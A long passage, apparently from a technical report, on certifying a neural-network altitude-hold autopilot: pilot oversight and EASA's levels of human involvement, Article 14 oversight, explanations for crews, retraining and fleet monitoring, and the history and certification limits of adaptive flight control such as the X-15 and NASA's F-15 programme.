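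With a firmer pull-up of 1.5 g, a pilot who takes eight seconds to respond at 400 feet clears the ground by about 110 feet. But an assessment that relies on a startled pilot both to react promptly and to pull up firmly repeats Boeing's mistake. The level A monitor is a better solution at low height, or the developer could restrict altitude hold to greater heights.

Slow faults give the pilot more time but are harder to notice. If the network lets the aeroplane sink at 100 feet per minute, nobody on board will feel it. An independent alert set to sound at a 300-foot error would give the first warning after three minutes. In cruise this is a minor deviation, but if the descent began at 400 feet, the aeroplane would be one minute from the ground when the alert sounded.

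### Overseeing a loop that runs 50 times a second

The altitude hold sends 20 elevator commands a second, and a faster inner loop might send 50. A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, and the faster loop would send ten commands in that time. It would have sent 400 in the eight seconds that the Lion Air crews took.

Even if the loop ran more slowly, a pilot could not review its commands. Whether 1.3 degrees of elevator is right depends on all six inputs at that moment, and a pilot could not work that out in time.

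Pilots can oversee what changes slowly enough for them to judge. They choose when to engage the altitude hold and what height it should keep. Before engaging it, they can check that the aeroplane is inside its operating domain, if the cockpit shows them the relevant limits. They then watch the height and vertical speed, and disconnect the network if either is wrong. The designers have to handle anything faster by setting limits in advance, as they do with the 0.2 g limiter.

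Disconnecting the network needs as much design work as engaging it. Many autopilots move the stabiliser automatically so that the elevator need not hold a steady load. If a faulty network holds the nose down for long enough, this automatic trim may move the stabiliser nose-down too. A pilot who then disconnects the network gets back an aeroplane that still tends to dive, as the Ethiopian crew did. The altitude hold therefore needs a limit on how far trim can move while the network is engaged, and the simulator trials should include recovery from that limit.

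### EASA's levels of human involvement

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The levels from 1A to 3B come from EASA's Issue 2 guidance. Level 0, for systems that work in the background, appears in EASA's September 2026 account of its framework. The flight-control examples here are invented, apart from the speed-sharing and drone-fleet cases, which follow EASA's own.

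| Level | Who decides | Who can override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | People, without direct contact with the AI | Nothing to override | A network estimates gust strength for later analysis |
| 1A: augmentation | The pilot | The pilot takes every action | A display predicts the aeroplane's height in ten seconds |
| 1B: assistance | The pilot, choosing among options | The pilot can ignore the advice | A cue suggests a pitch angle |
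| 2A: cooperation | The pilot directs, and the system carries out set tasks | The pilot, at any time | The altitude hold |
| 2B: collaboration | The pilot and the system share decisions | The pilot, for every action | The system manages speed while the pilot manages pitch, and they can exchange tasks |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system | A person, when alerted and when safety requires it | An operator ends one drone's flight while supervising a fleet |
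| 3B: non-supervised automation | The system | Nobody | A cargo drone flies with no one watching |

EASA classifies a system by its high-level task. For the altitude hold, the pilot oversees the decision to hold 10,000 feet, and the individual elevator commands are part of carrying it out. Level 2A would otherwise seem impossible for this system, because EASA expects the pilot to be able to check every decision and intervene in every action. EASA also warns applicants against splitting a system into small functions that the user was never supposed to supervise, because the resulting level could be too high.

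A system's level is determined by the most it can do, even if it usually does less. An altitude hold that could also choose a new height and negotiate it with the pilot would be at Level 2B for the whole flight. If the level is in doubt, the applicant must assume the higher one.

A higher level of automation can leave the pilot with more to do in an emergency. A pilot at Level 1B is already flying the aeroplane and can ignore a bad cue. At Level 2A, the pilot has to notice the fault, disconnect the network and start flying, perhaps after an hour of watching. The levels describe who has authority but do not establish that the person can use it in time. EASA acknowledges that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

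### Remote oversight, delegated oversight and Article 14

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 3 guidance of June 2026 offers two ways to keep some oversight at Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

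Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, and resist relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

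Piloted aircraft fit most of this easily, but an aeroplane in flight can't make itself safe by stopping, as a factory robot can. The safe state for the altitude hold is therefore a trimmed aeroplane under the control of a pilot or a conventional backup.

Remote oversight keeps a person involved but weakens the claim that they will notice a problem and act in time. The operator depends on the system to raise an alert, and then has to work out what that aircraft is doing while supervising several others. Suppose an operator supervises ten drones, each of which raises an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes to resolve. Nearly one alert in four will arrive while the operator is busy with another drone. Many more would have to wait if a storm affected all ten at once. The drones therefore need to stay safe on their own for several minutes, which limits how much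 of their safety case can rest on the operator.

Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which calls for oversight by natural persons. EASA has some flexibility because the Act applies to aviation indirectly, through rules that only have to take its requirements into account. People would still set the oversight system's limits and could examine its records, but nobody would exercise judgement during the flight.

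An oversight system that enforces only written limits resembles the run-time monitors that engineers already know how to certify, but it cannot respond to a danger that nobody listed. A system that could handle unlisted dangers as a person might would be at least as hard to certify as the controller it oversees. The first kind is worth having, but it is not a replacement for human oversight.

### Explanations for pilots and investigators

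EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI system produced its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. It distinguishes the information users need during operations from what engineers, regulators and accident investigators need before or after operations.

A pilot needs an explanation that helps them decide what to do next. For the altitude hold, the message "heights disagree, altitude hold off" is useful because it identifies the problem and makes clear who is now flying. A list of which of the 128 hidden units were on would be accurate but wouldn't help the pilot act. During normal flight, the cockpit should show the selected height, whether the limiter is restricting the network, and how close the aeroplane is to the edge of the operating domain. If the limiter stays active for more than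 a second or two in calm air, that is an early sign of trouble.

More information can also make things worse. One bad sensor triggered several warnings for the crews on the 737 MAX, but nothing identified the most urgent action. The NTSB compares this with Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. The French investigators found that the failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blockage or find the right procedure. The NTSB recommended design standards for tools that direct pilots to the most important action when many alerts appear together.

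The designers of the 737 MAX had planned a message to show when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software error disabled it on aeroplanes without an optional display, including the Lion Air aircraft. An accurate message about the cause might have helped the crew, and the mechanics who worked on the aeroplane the night before, more than the warnings about its effects did.

Investigators have months to work, not seconds, and they need to reconstruct what the controller did. This is unusually easy for the altitude hold. Recording its six inputs, its command and the limiter's status 20 times a second produces 640 bytes of data a second, or about 58 megabytes over 25 hours. Because the weights are frozen, an investigator can run the recorded inputs through the same network and reproduce every command.

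The investigator can then change one input at a time. If the network no longer commands a dive when given the true airspeed instead of the recorded one, the bad reading explains the command. If it still commands a dive, the investigator can turn to the training records.

Neither kind of explanation helps much in a two-second emergency. A pilot flying at 60 metres without a limiter has time, at best, to obey an instruction to pull up, but not to consider the reason for it.

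### Who should have the final say

Some developers and pilots hold that a human must keep the authority to decide, including the European Cockpit Association and Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit assistant was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the company says in a description that Ryan quotes. One argument is that EASA still holds the human accountable for the operation at Level 2, which would be unfair if the human could not overrule the system.

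People can also deal with situations that designers did not foresee. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, no automatic system detected that MCAS was acting on a false reading. The pilots worked out how to stop it without knowing that MCAS existed.

Supporters of automatic protection can point out that people sometimes have very little time to react, and that Auto GCAS has rescued unconscious pilots. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents. That finding makes pilots look worse than they are, because accident records leave out the flights on which a pilot corrected a fault.

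MCAS is difficult evidence for both sides of the argument over human oversight. The pilots did not provide the protection that the safety assessment expected, but the hazard came from an automatic system. MCAS had too much authority over the stabiliser for a function that relied on one sensor, and it kept activating after the pilots had countered it.

The time available to respond is a better guide to what the human must oversee than a general preference for people or machines. If a fault can become unrecoverable within a few seconds, an automatic limit or backup should act first, using sensors that do not share the controller's faults. Decisions that can wait a minute, such as whether to use altitude hold, should stay with the pilot. On the example aeroplane, the pilot could disconnect the network at any time but could not remove the limiter while the network was engaged.

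This division becomes harder to maintain with fewer pilots. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with a reduced crew and shares tasks with them. A second human pilot also notices when the first is ill, asleep or mistaken. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise could not yet be shown to be as safe as flying with two.

Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, said in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that air taxi developers planned to start with a pilot on board and remove the pilot later. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) suggests that air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft without a pilot on board to make or supervise every decision, and raises the question of who would authorise a change of route in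 mid-air.

Removing the pilot also changes the hazard assessment of systems that otherwise stay the same. Losing altitude hold in cruise is a minor failure on the example aeroplane because the pilot can fly by hand. On an air taxi with nobody to take over, losing it could be catastrophic unless a backup controller works. The developer would then need level A evidence for automatic recovery, including recovery from faults that the crew handles in today's safety cases.

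## Retraining, monitoring and learning after approval

The tests, proofs and crew trials described so far concern one version of the altitude hold on one type of aeroplane. They apply to later flights only while the 4,673 numbers, the code that evaluates them, the processor and the operating domain stay the same.

### What approval freezes

EASA's Issue 2 guidance covers only frozen models. EASA expects the developer to keep the training, validation and test data under version control, along with the tools that processed them. An engineer should be able to retrieve all of it years later and repeat the training.

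The operating domain can change even if nobody modifies the flight computer. If the manufacturer raises the maximum weight from 78 to 80 tonnes, the same network has to control a heavier aeroplane than any it was tested on. The FAA expects developers to plan for the conditions the product will meet throughout its life. It handles later departures from those conditions through the aircraft's continuous operational safety programme, as it would for conventional equipment.

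A new processor or new training software requires an impact analysis, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. EASA goes through its objectives one by one for four kinds of change:

| Change | Data evidence | Training evidence | Evidence on the flight computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in a new place, such as another airport | Redo | Redo from the generalisation bounds onwards | Redo nearly all |
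| New function | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| New version of the training software | Reuse | Redo | Redo |
| New processor | Reuse | Reuse | Redo |

After any of these changes, the applicant must also reconfirm that the checks on the data, the model and the flight version are complete. The list does not include retraining a network to fix a fault, which changes the data and the weights but not the function. A cautious developer would therefore plan to redo all three kinds of evidence.

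### Retraining on 5,000 flights

Suppose airlines report that the altitude hold sometimes oscillates in strong gusts when the centre of gravity is near its rear limit. The developer collects recordings from 5,000 flights, each with two hours of altitude hold, which gives 720 million sets of readings. (All the figures in this case are invented.)

The recorded elevator commands can't serve as correct answers, because the faulty network produced them. The developer has to run the trusted autopilot on the recorded readings to get new answers.

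The recordings also contain very little of the data the developer needs. If strong gusts occupy 0.1% of flying time, they account for 10 of the 10,000 hours. Most of the rest is steady cruise, and adding it dilutes the original training data. Suppose 5% of the original 100 million examples came from below 1,500 feet, but only 0.2% of the new readings do. In the combined set, the share falls to 0.8%. Because training minimises the average error, mistakes near the ground now count about a sixth as much as before. A network retrained to fly better in turbulence could therefore get worse at holding an altitude of 400 feet.

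The developer can avoid the dilution by adding only the turbulent hours and a sample of the others. But even one well-chosen example changes the network's behaviour elsewhere, as the two-unit network from the discussion of proofs shows. With its outgoing weights written out, it is

u = w₁ r(x) − w₂ r(x − 1)

where x is again the height shortfall in hundreds of feet and both weights start at 1. At 200 feet low, the command is 1 degree. Suppose it should be 1.2.

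Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the command. At x = 2, w₁ has twice the effect of w₂, so w₁ rises to 1.08 and w₂ falls to 0.96. The command at 200 feet is now 1.2 degrees, as intended, but the command at 50 feet has also grown, from 0.5 to 0.54, although no training example specified that increase. If the loop had a gain margin of 2 for small errors, it now has 1.85. Setting w₂ to 0.8 and leaving w₁ alone would have fixed the command at 200 feet without affecting errors below 100 feet, but both solutions fit the example equally well. Adding examples at 50 feet would reduce the unwanted change there, by an amount limited by their share of the data.

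Retraining the altitude hold cannot confine the change to turbulence, because gust speed is not among the network's inputs. Its six inputs can have the same values in a gust as in calm air just after the pilot selects a new height, and the network has to give the same command in both cases. The developer could add an input that measures gusts, but that would be a new design.

### What has to be redone

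By contrast, a change to written code can be local. The software in the earlier example disengages altitude hold when two height measurements disagree for 20 cycles. To make that 30 cycles, an engineer changes one requirement and one number, follows the trace links to the affected tests, checks what else uses the result and reruns those tests. Other changes to written code have wider effects. Raising a conventional controller's gain on height error alters every flight too, but the engineer can calculate how and show that the height comparison still works as before.

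For the retrained network, the developer might sort the evidence like this:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and requirements | Keep, unless the fault exposed a missing requirement |
| Limiter, monitor and backup | Keep, if their connections to the network are unchanged |
| Code that evaluates the network | Keep the reviews; repeat the tests with the new weights |
| Coverage of the domain by the training data | Redo for the combined data |
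| Proofs about the network and the closed loop | Redo, because they concern the old weights |
| Simulated flights | Redo all; the domain and service tests take about 33 hours on 100 fast machines |
| Tests on the flight computer | Redo, about 17 hours |
| Flight tests | Repeat in turbulence and at the corners of the domain |

For a network this small, the computing takes less time than the test flights, reviews and approval. The FAA requires safety assurance for every new version and recognises that this limits how often developers can release one. It wants future methods to be proportionate to the revision. One sensible way to save work would be to run the old and new networks through the same simulated flights and have engineers study every flight that the old one passed and the new one failed. A solver could also bound the difference between their commands across the domain.

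Real flights provide only a weak independent test of the repair. Suppose the developer keeps 1,000 of the 5,000 flights out of training. If each encounter with strong gusts lasts six minutes, those flights contain about 20 encounters. Even if the new network handles all 20, its failure rate could be as high as 14% per encounter, at 95% confidence. The recordings also show how the aeroplane moved under the old network's commands, so engineers have to estimate the gusts from the recordings and test the new network against them in the simulator.

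While the fleet keeps flying in the meantime, the manufacturer can tell crews not to use altitude hold in strong turbulence. This narrows the operating domain without changing the controller's weights.

### Monitoring in service

According to EASA, airlines need recorded data to check that their crews are using the AI system safely, manufacturers need it to check that their design assumptions still hold, and accident investigators need it to reconstruct what happened. Only investigators need a crash-protected recorder. Recording has to start no later than the AI system does, and the data has to be sufficient to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs and to measure how far it deviated from its expected behaviour.

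For the altitude hold, the record should include height, the aircraft's weight, estimated centre of gravity, vertical acceleration and the version of the network's weights, as well as the six inputs and the elevator command. Recording should continue for a minute or so after the pilot disconnects the network. Pilots will tend to disconnect it when it is flying badly, so if recording stopped then, the archive would leave out how the worst cases ended.

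EASA wants the system to monitor the distribution of its inputs as well as their range. Strong gusts could become three times as common, perhaps because an airline has opened new routes, while every gust stays within the permitted limit. The manufacturer therefore has to set a measure, a target, an alert threshold and an evaluation period in advance. For strong gusts, the target might be 10 encounters per 1,000 flight hours, with an alert at 20. If encounters were independent, false alerts would occur in about one period in 300, and a tripled rate would trigger an alert in 98% of periods. A single storm can affect several aeroplanes, so real counts would vary more and the threshold might have to be higher.

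Fleet data can also reveal conditions that the onboard monitor misses. A wrongly loaded aeroplane may keep all six inputs in range, but it needs a different elevator or stabiliser position in steady cruise. An analyst can find the mistake after the flight by comparing that position with the loading figures.

| Who acts | When | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the aeroplane | Within a second of detecting an exit from the domain | Disengages the network and alerts the crew |
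| Pilots | Within seconds | Fly by hand |
| Airline | Days to weeks | Reviews flight data, changes its procedures and reports problems |
| Manufacturer | Weeks to months, or at once for a serious event | Investigates, reports possible unsafe conditions, restricts use or retrains |
| Regulator | When it finds an unsafe condition | Issues an airworthiness directive with a deadline for action |

The times are illustrative, but the last two rows are based on duties that already apply to conventional equipment. For AI systems, EASA suggests that authorities also ask how the applicant will detect drifting data, cyber threats and misuse after deployment.

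### The X-15 and the 1967 accident

A fault found this way can take months to fix. A controller that adjusts itself in flight could respond in seconds, and engineers have been trying to build one since the 1950s.

Honeywell's MH-96 flight controller flew on the third X-15, a rocket aircraft that reached the edge of space. The air's density changed so much during a flight that one fixed gain would have been too weak in thin air or too strong in dense air. The MH-96, which had no neural network, raised its gain until the control surfaces began a small, steady oscillation, then lowered it slightly. This made the aircraft respond about as strongly as it could without becoming unstable.

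On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams was climbing to 266,000 feet in the X-15 when an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams apparently misread an instrument and steered further off, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at around 120,000 feet in a steep dive, then began to pitch rapidly up and down.

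The MH-96 should have lowered its gain as the air thickened, but the gain stayed high. The tail surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, so they could not keep up with the commands. The oscillation continued until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. The adaptive system prevented a recovery that might otherwise have been possible, though it did not start the accident.

### NASA's F-15 and later flights

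NASA flew neural networks on a modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme. The networks flown in 1999 were trained beforehand to estimate the aircraft's aerodynamics. A later version changed its weights during flight. A conventional controller guided the aircraft toward an ideal response, and the network learned a correction from the remaining difference between the actual and ideal responses.

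The team simulated damage in software, so the pilot could cancel it. One test used the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, to make the aircraft less stable in pitch. Adaptation improved the stability margins and brought the response closer to the ideal, but the weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring.

In another test, the software froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, and pilots rated the handling in formation flight with and without adaptation. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response but left the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. Pilots also learn to compensate for damage, so an adaptive controller has to work with a person whose behaviour is changing too.

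NASA then tested how simple an adaptive controller could be. In F/A-18 flights that began in 2010, it compared three designs, the simplest of which adjusted one number in pitch and one in roll. Engineers can test that controller across the whole range of both numbers, which is impossible with thousands of weights. In 2015, researchers flew another method, L1 adaptive control, on a Learjet that can imitate other aircraft. L1 estimates changes quickly but filters the correction before it reaches the control surfaces, so fast learning does not require equally fast surface movements. It helped keep the handling consistent under simulated failures.

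### Why stability proofs were not enough

Many adaptive laws have stability proofs, and a simple one shows what they leave out. Let x be the pitch rate in degrees per second. The aircraft and its controller follow

dx/dt = ax + u, with u = −θx + c

where a is unknown, c is the pilot's command and θ is the gain that the controller adjusts. The designer wants the aircraft to behave like a model whose pitch rate m follows dm/dt = −2m + c. The gain that achieves this is θ* = a + 2, but the controller cannot calculate it without knowing a. Instead, it measures the error e = x − m and changes its gain according to

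dθ/dt = γex

where γ sets the speed of learning. The proof uses the Lyapunov function V = e² + (θ − θ*)²/γ. Substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −4e², so V never increases, and for any bounded command the error dies away whatever the value of a.

The proof is correct for an aircraft with perfect sensors and no delay. In steady flight with no command, m is zero and e equals x, so the gain changes at the rate γx². This rate is never negative, so sensor noise can only push the gain up. If γ is 1 and the measured pitch rate typically fluctuates by 0.1 degrees per second, the gain rises by 0.01 every second. With a = 0 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable once the gain passes about 15.7. Starting from the correct value of 2, the gain reaches that level after about 23 minutes of smooth, level flight.

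Engineers know several remedies, such as pausing the adaptation when the error is small. But with noise or disturbances, they can usually prove only that the error stays within some bound, which may be too wide to be useful. The original proof already has a similar weakness, because it allows the error to reach 3 degrees per second before dying away if damage suddenly changes θ* by 3. Setting γ to 100 reduces this limit to 0.3 but makes the gain drift 100 times faster.

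Certification also requires more than stability. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) reviewed adaptive and intelligent algorithms and identified the certification gaps for each approach. They write that current civil processes rest on the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Engineers can specify an adaptive controller's learning rule in advance, but the gains it will use after 500 hours depend on flights that have not happened yet. The rule could meet its stability proof and the aircraft could still overshoot the selected height by too much.

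Jacklin (2008) wrote in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that truly adaptive flight control had not reached commercial use after five decades of research, and blamed the certification process. Aircraft did use gain scheduling, a partial form of adaptation in which engineers choose the gains for each speed and altitude beforehand. Ten years later, Nguyen (2018) still listed certification gaps among the subjects for discussion in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*.

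It might help to base approval on a safety case instead, in which the applicant argues directly from evidence that the system is safe. Rushby (2009) argued in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* that standards such as DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, work well in conservative fields because they build on long experience, but are likely to work less well where technology changes faster than the standards. A stability proof can be part of a safety case, but the applicant would still need evidence for the proof's assumptions about noise and delay.

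### Learned and learning AI

The FAA distinguishes between learned AI, which is frozen before use, and learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A developer can show that each version of a learned AI is safe before it flies. The FAA considers this impossible for learning AI, so the evidence has to cover the learning process itself. If a fleet of 200 aeroplanes flew five times a day and each altitude hold updated its weights after every flight, the fleet would produce 1,000 new controllers a day, each needing 33 hours of simulation on 100 machines.

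The FAA treats AI that keeps learning in operation as a research topic and suggests it may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning warns that traditional design assurance is not enough for systems that keep improving in service.

In Europe, the proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, but a developer can complete that kind of training before the first flight, so the addition does not imply approval of in-flight learning. EASA does not mention learning in service in its announcement of the proposal, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* does not list it among the later extensions to the DS.AI specifications. As of December 2026, neither regulator offers an established route to approval for a controller that learns in flight.

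### Control after damage

The best reason for in-flight learning is that damage can make an aeroplane respond in ways its controller was never designed for. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, called adaptive flight control "critically needed" to keep damaged aircraft manageable. In 1989, an engine failure on United Airlines Flight 232 disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City. The aeroplane crashed there, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

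A controller can handle some failures like this without learning in flight. In 1995, NASA landed an MD-11 airliner using only computer-controlled engine thrust, with a control law that engineers had designed beforehand. A developer can also train a network on thousands of simulated failures and then freeze its weights.

The example altitude hold could not do this well, because it receives only the present readings and cannot tell a weak elevator from a healthy one. If it received all six readings for each of the last 20 time steps, it could compare the elevator's movements with the aeroplane's response and give larger commands when the elevator was weak. It would have 120 inputs and 11,969 parameters. Its behaviour would adapt, but its weights would not change, so it would still count as learned AI. An investigator could reproduce any command from the second of readings that produced it.

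Testing such a network would be a large but feasible job. With 500 kinds of damage, 30,000 combinations of flight conditions and 300 flights for each, the developer would need 4.5 billion simulated flights, which would take about two months on 100 fast machines. The larger problem is knowing how a damaged aeroplane flies. Engineers can simulate a jammed elevator fairly well, but a torn wing is much harder, and the network may respond badly to kinds of damage that nobody thought to include.

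In-flight learning could help most with this unforeseen damage, but either the pilot or an automatic system has to switch it on. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, considered automatic switching impossible to certify and doubted that pilots would ever use a manual switch. On a healthy aircraft, a certified controller can keep the adaptive one within limits. After damage, those limits may have to be removed, which again raises the problem of how to trigger the switch.

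False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose damage that only in-flight learning can handle occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and the damage detector gives a false alarm once in 100,000. The learning controller would then take over 100 healthy aeroplanes for every damaged one. If it lost control of one healthy aeroplane in 100, it would cause as many accidents as it could prevent. For foreseeable failures, a frozen network trained on them is the better choice, because engineers can test it on both healthy and damaged aeroplanes and leave it on for the whole flight.
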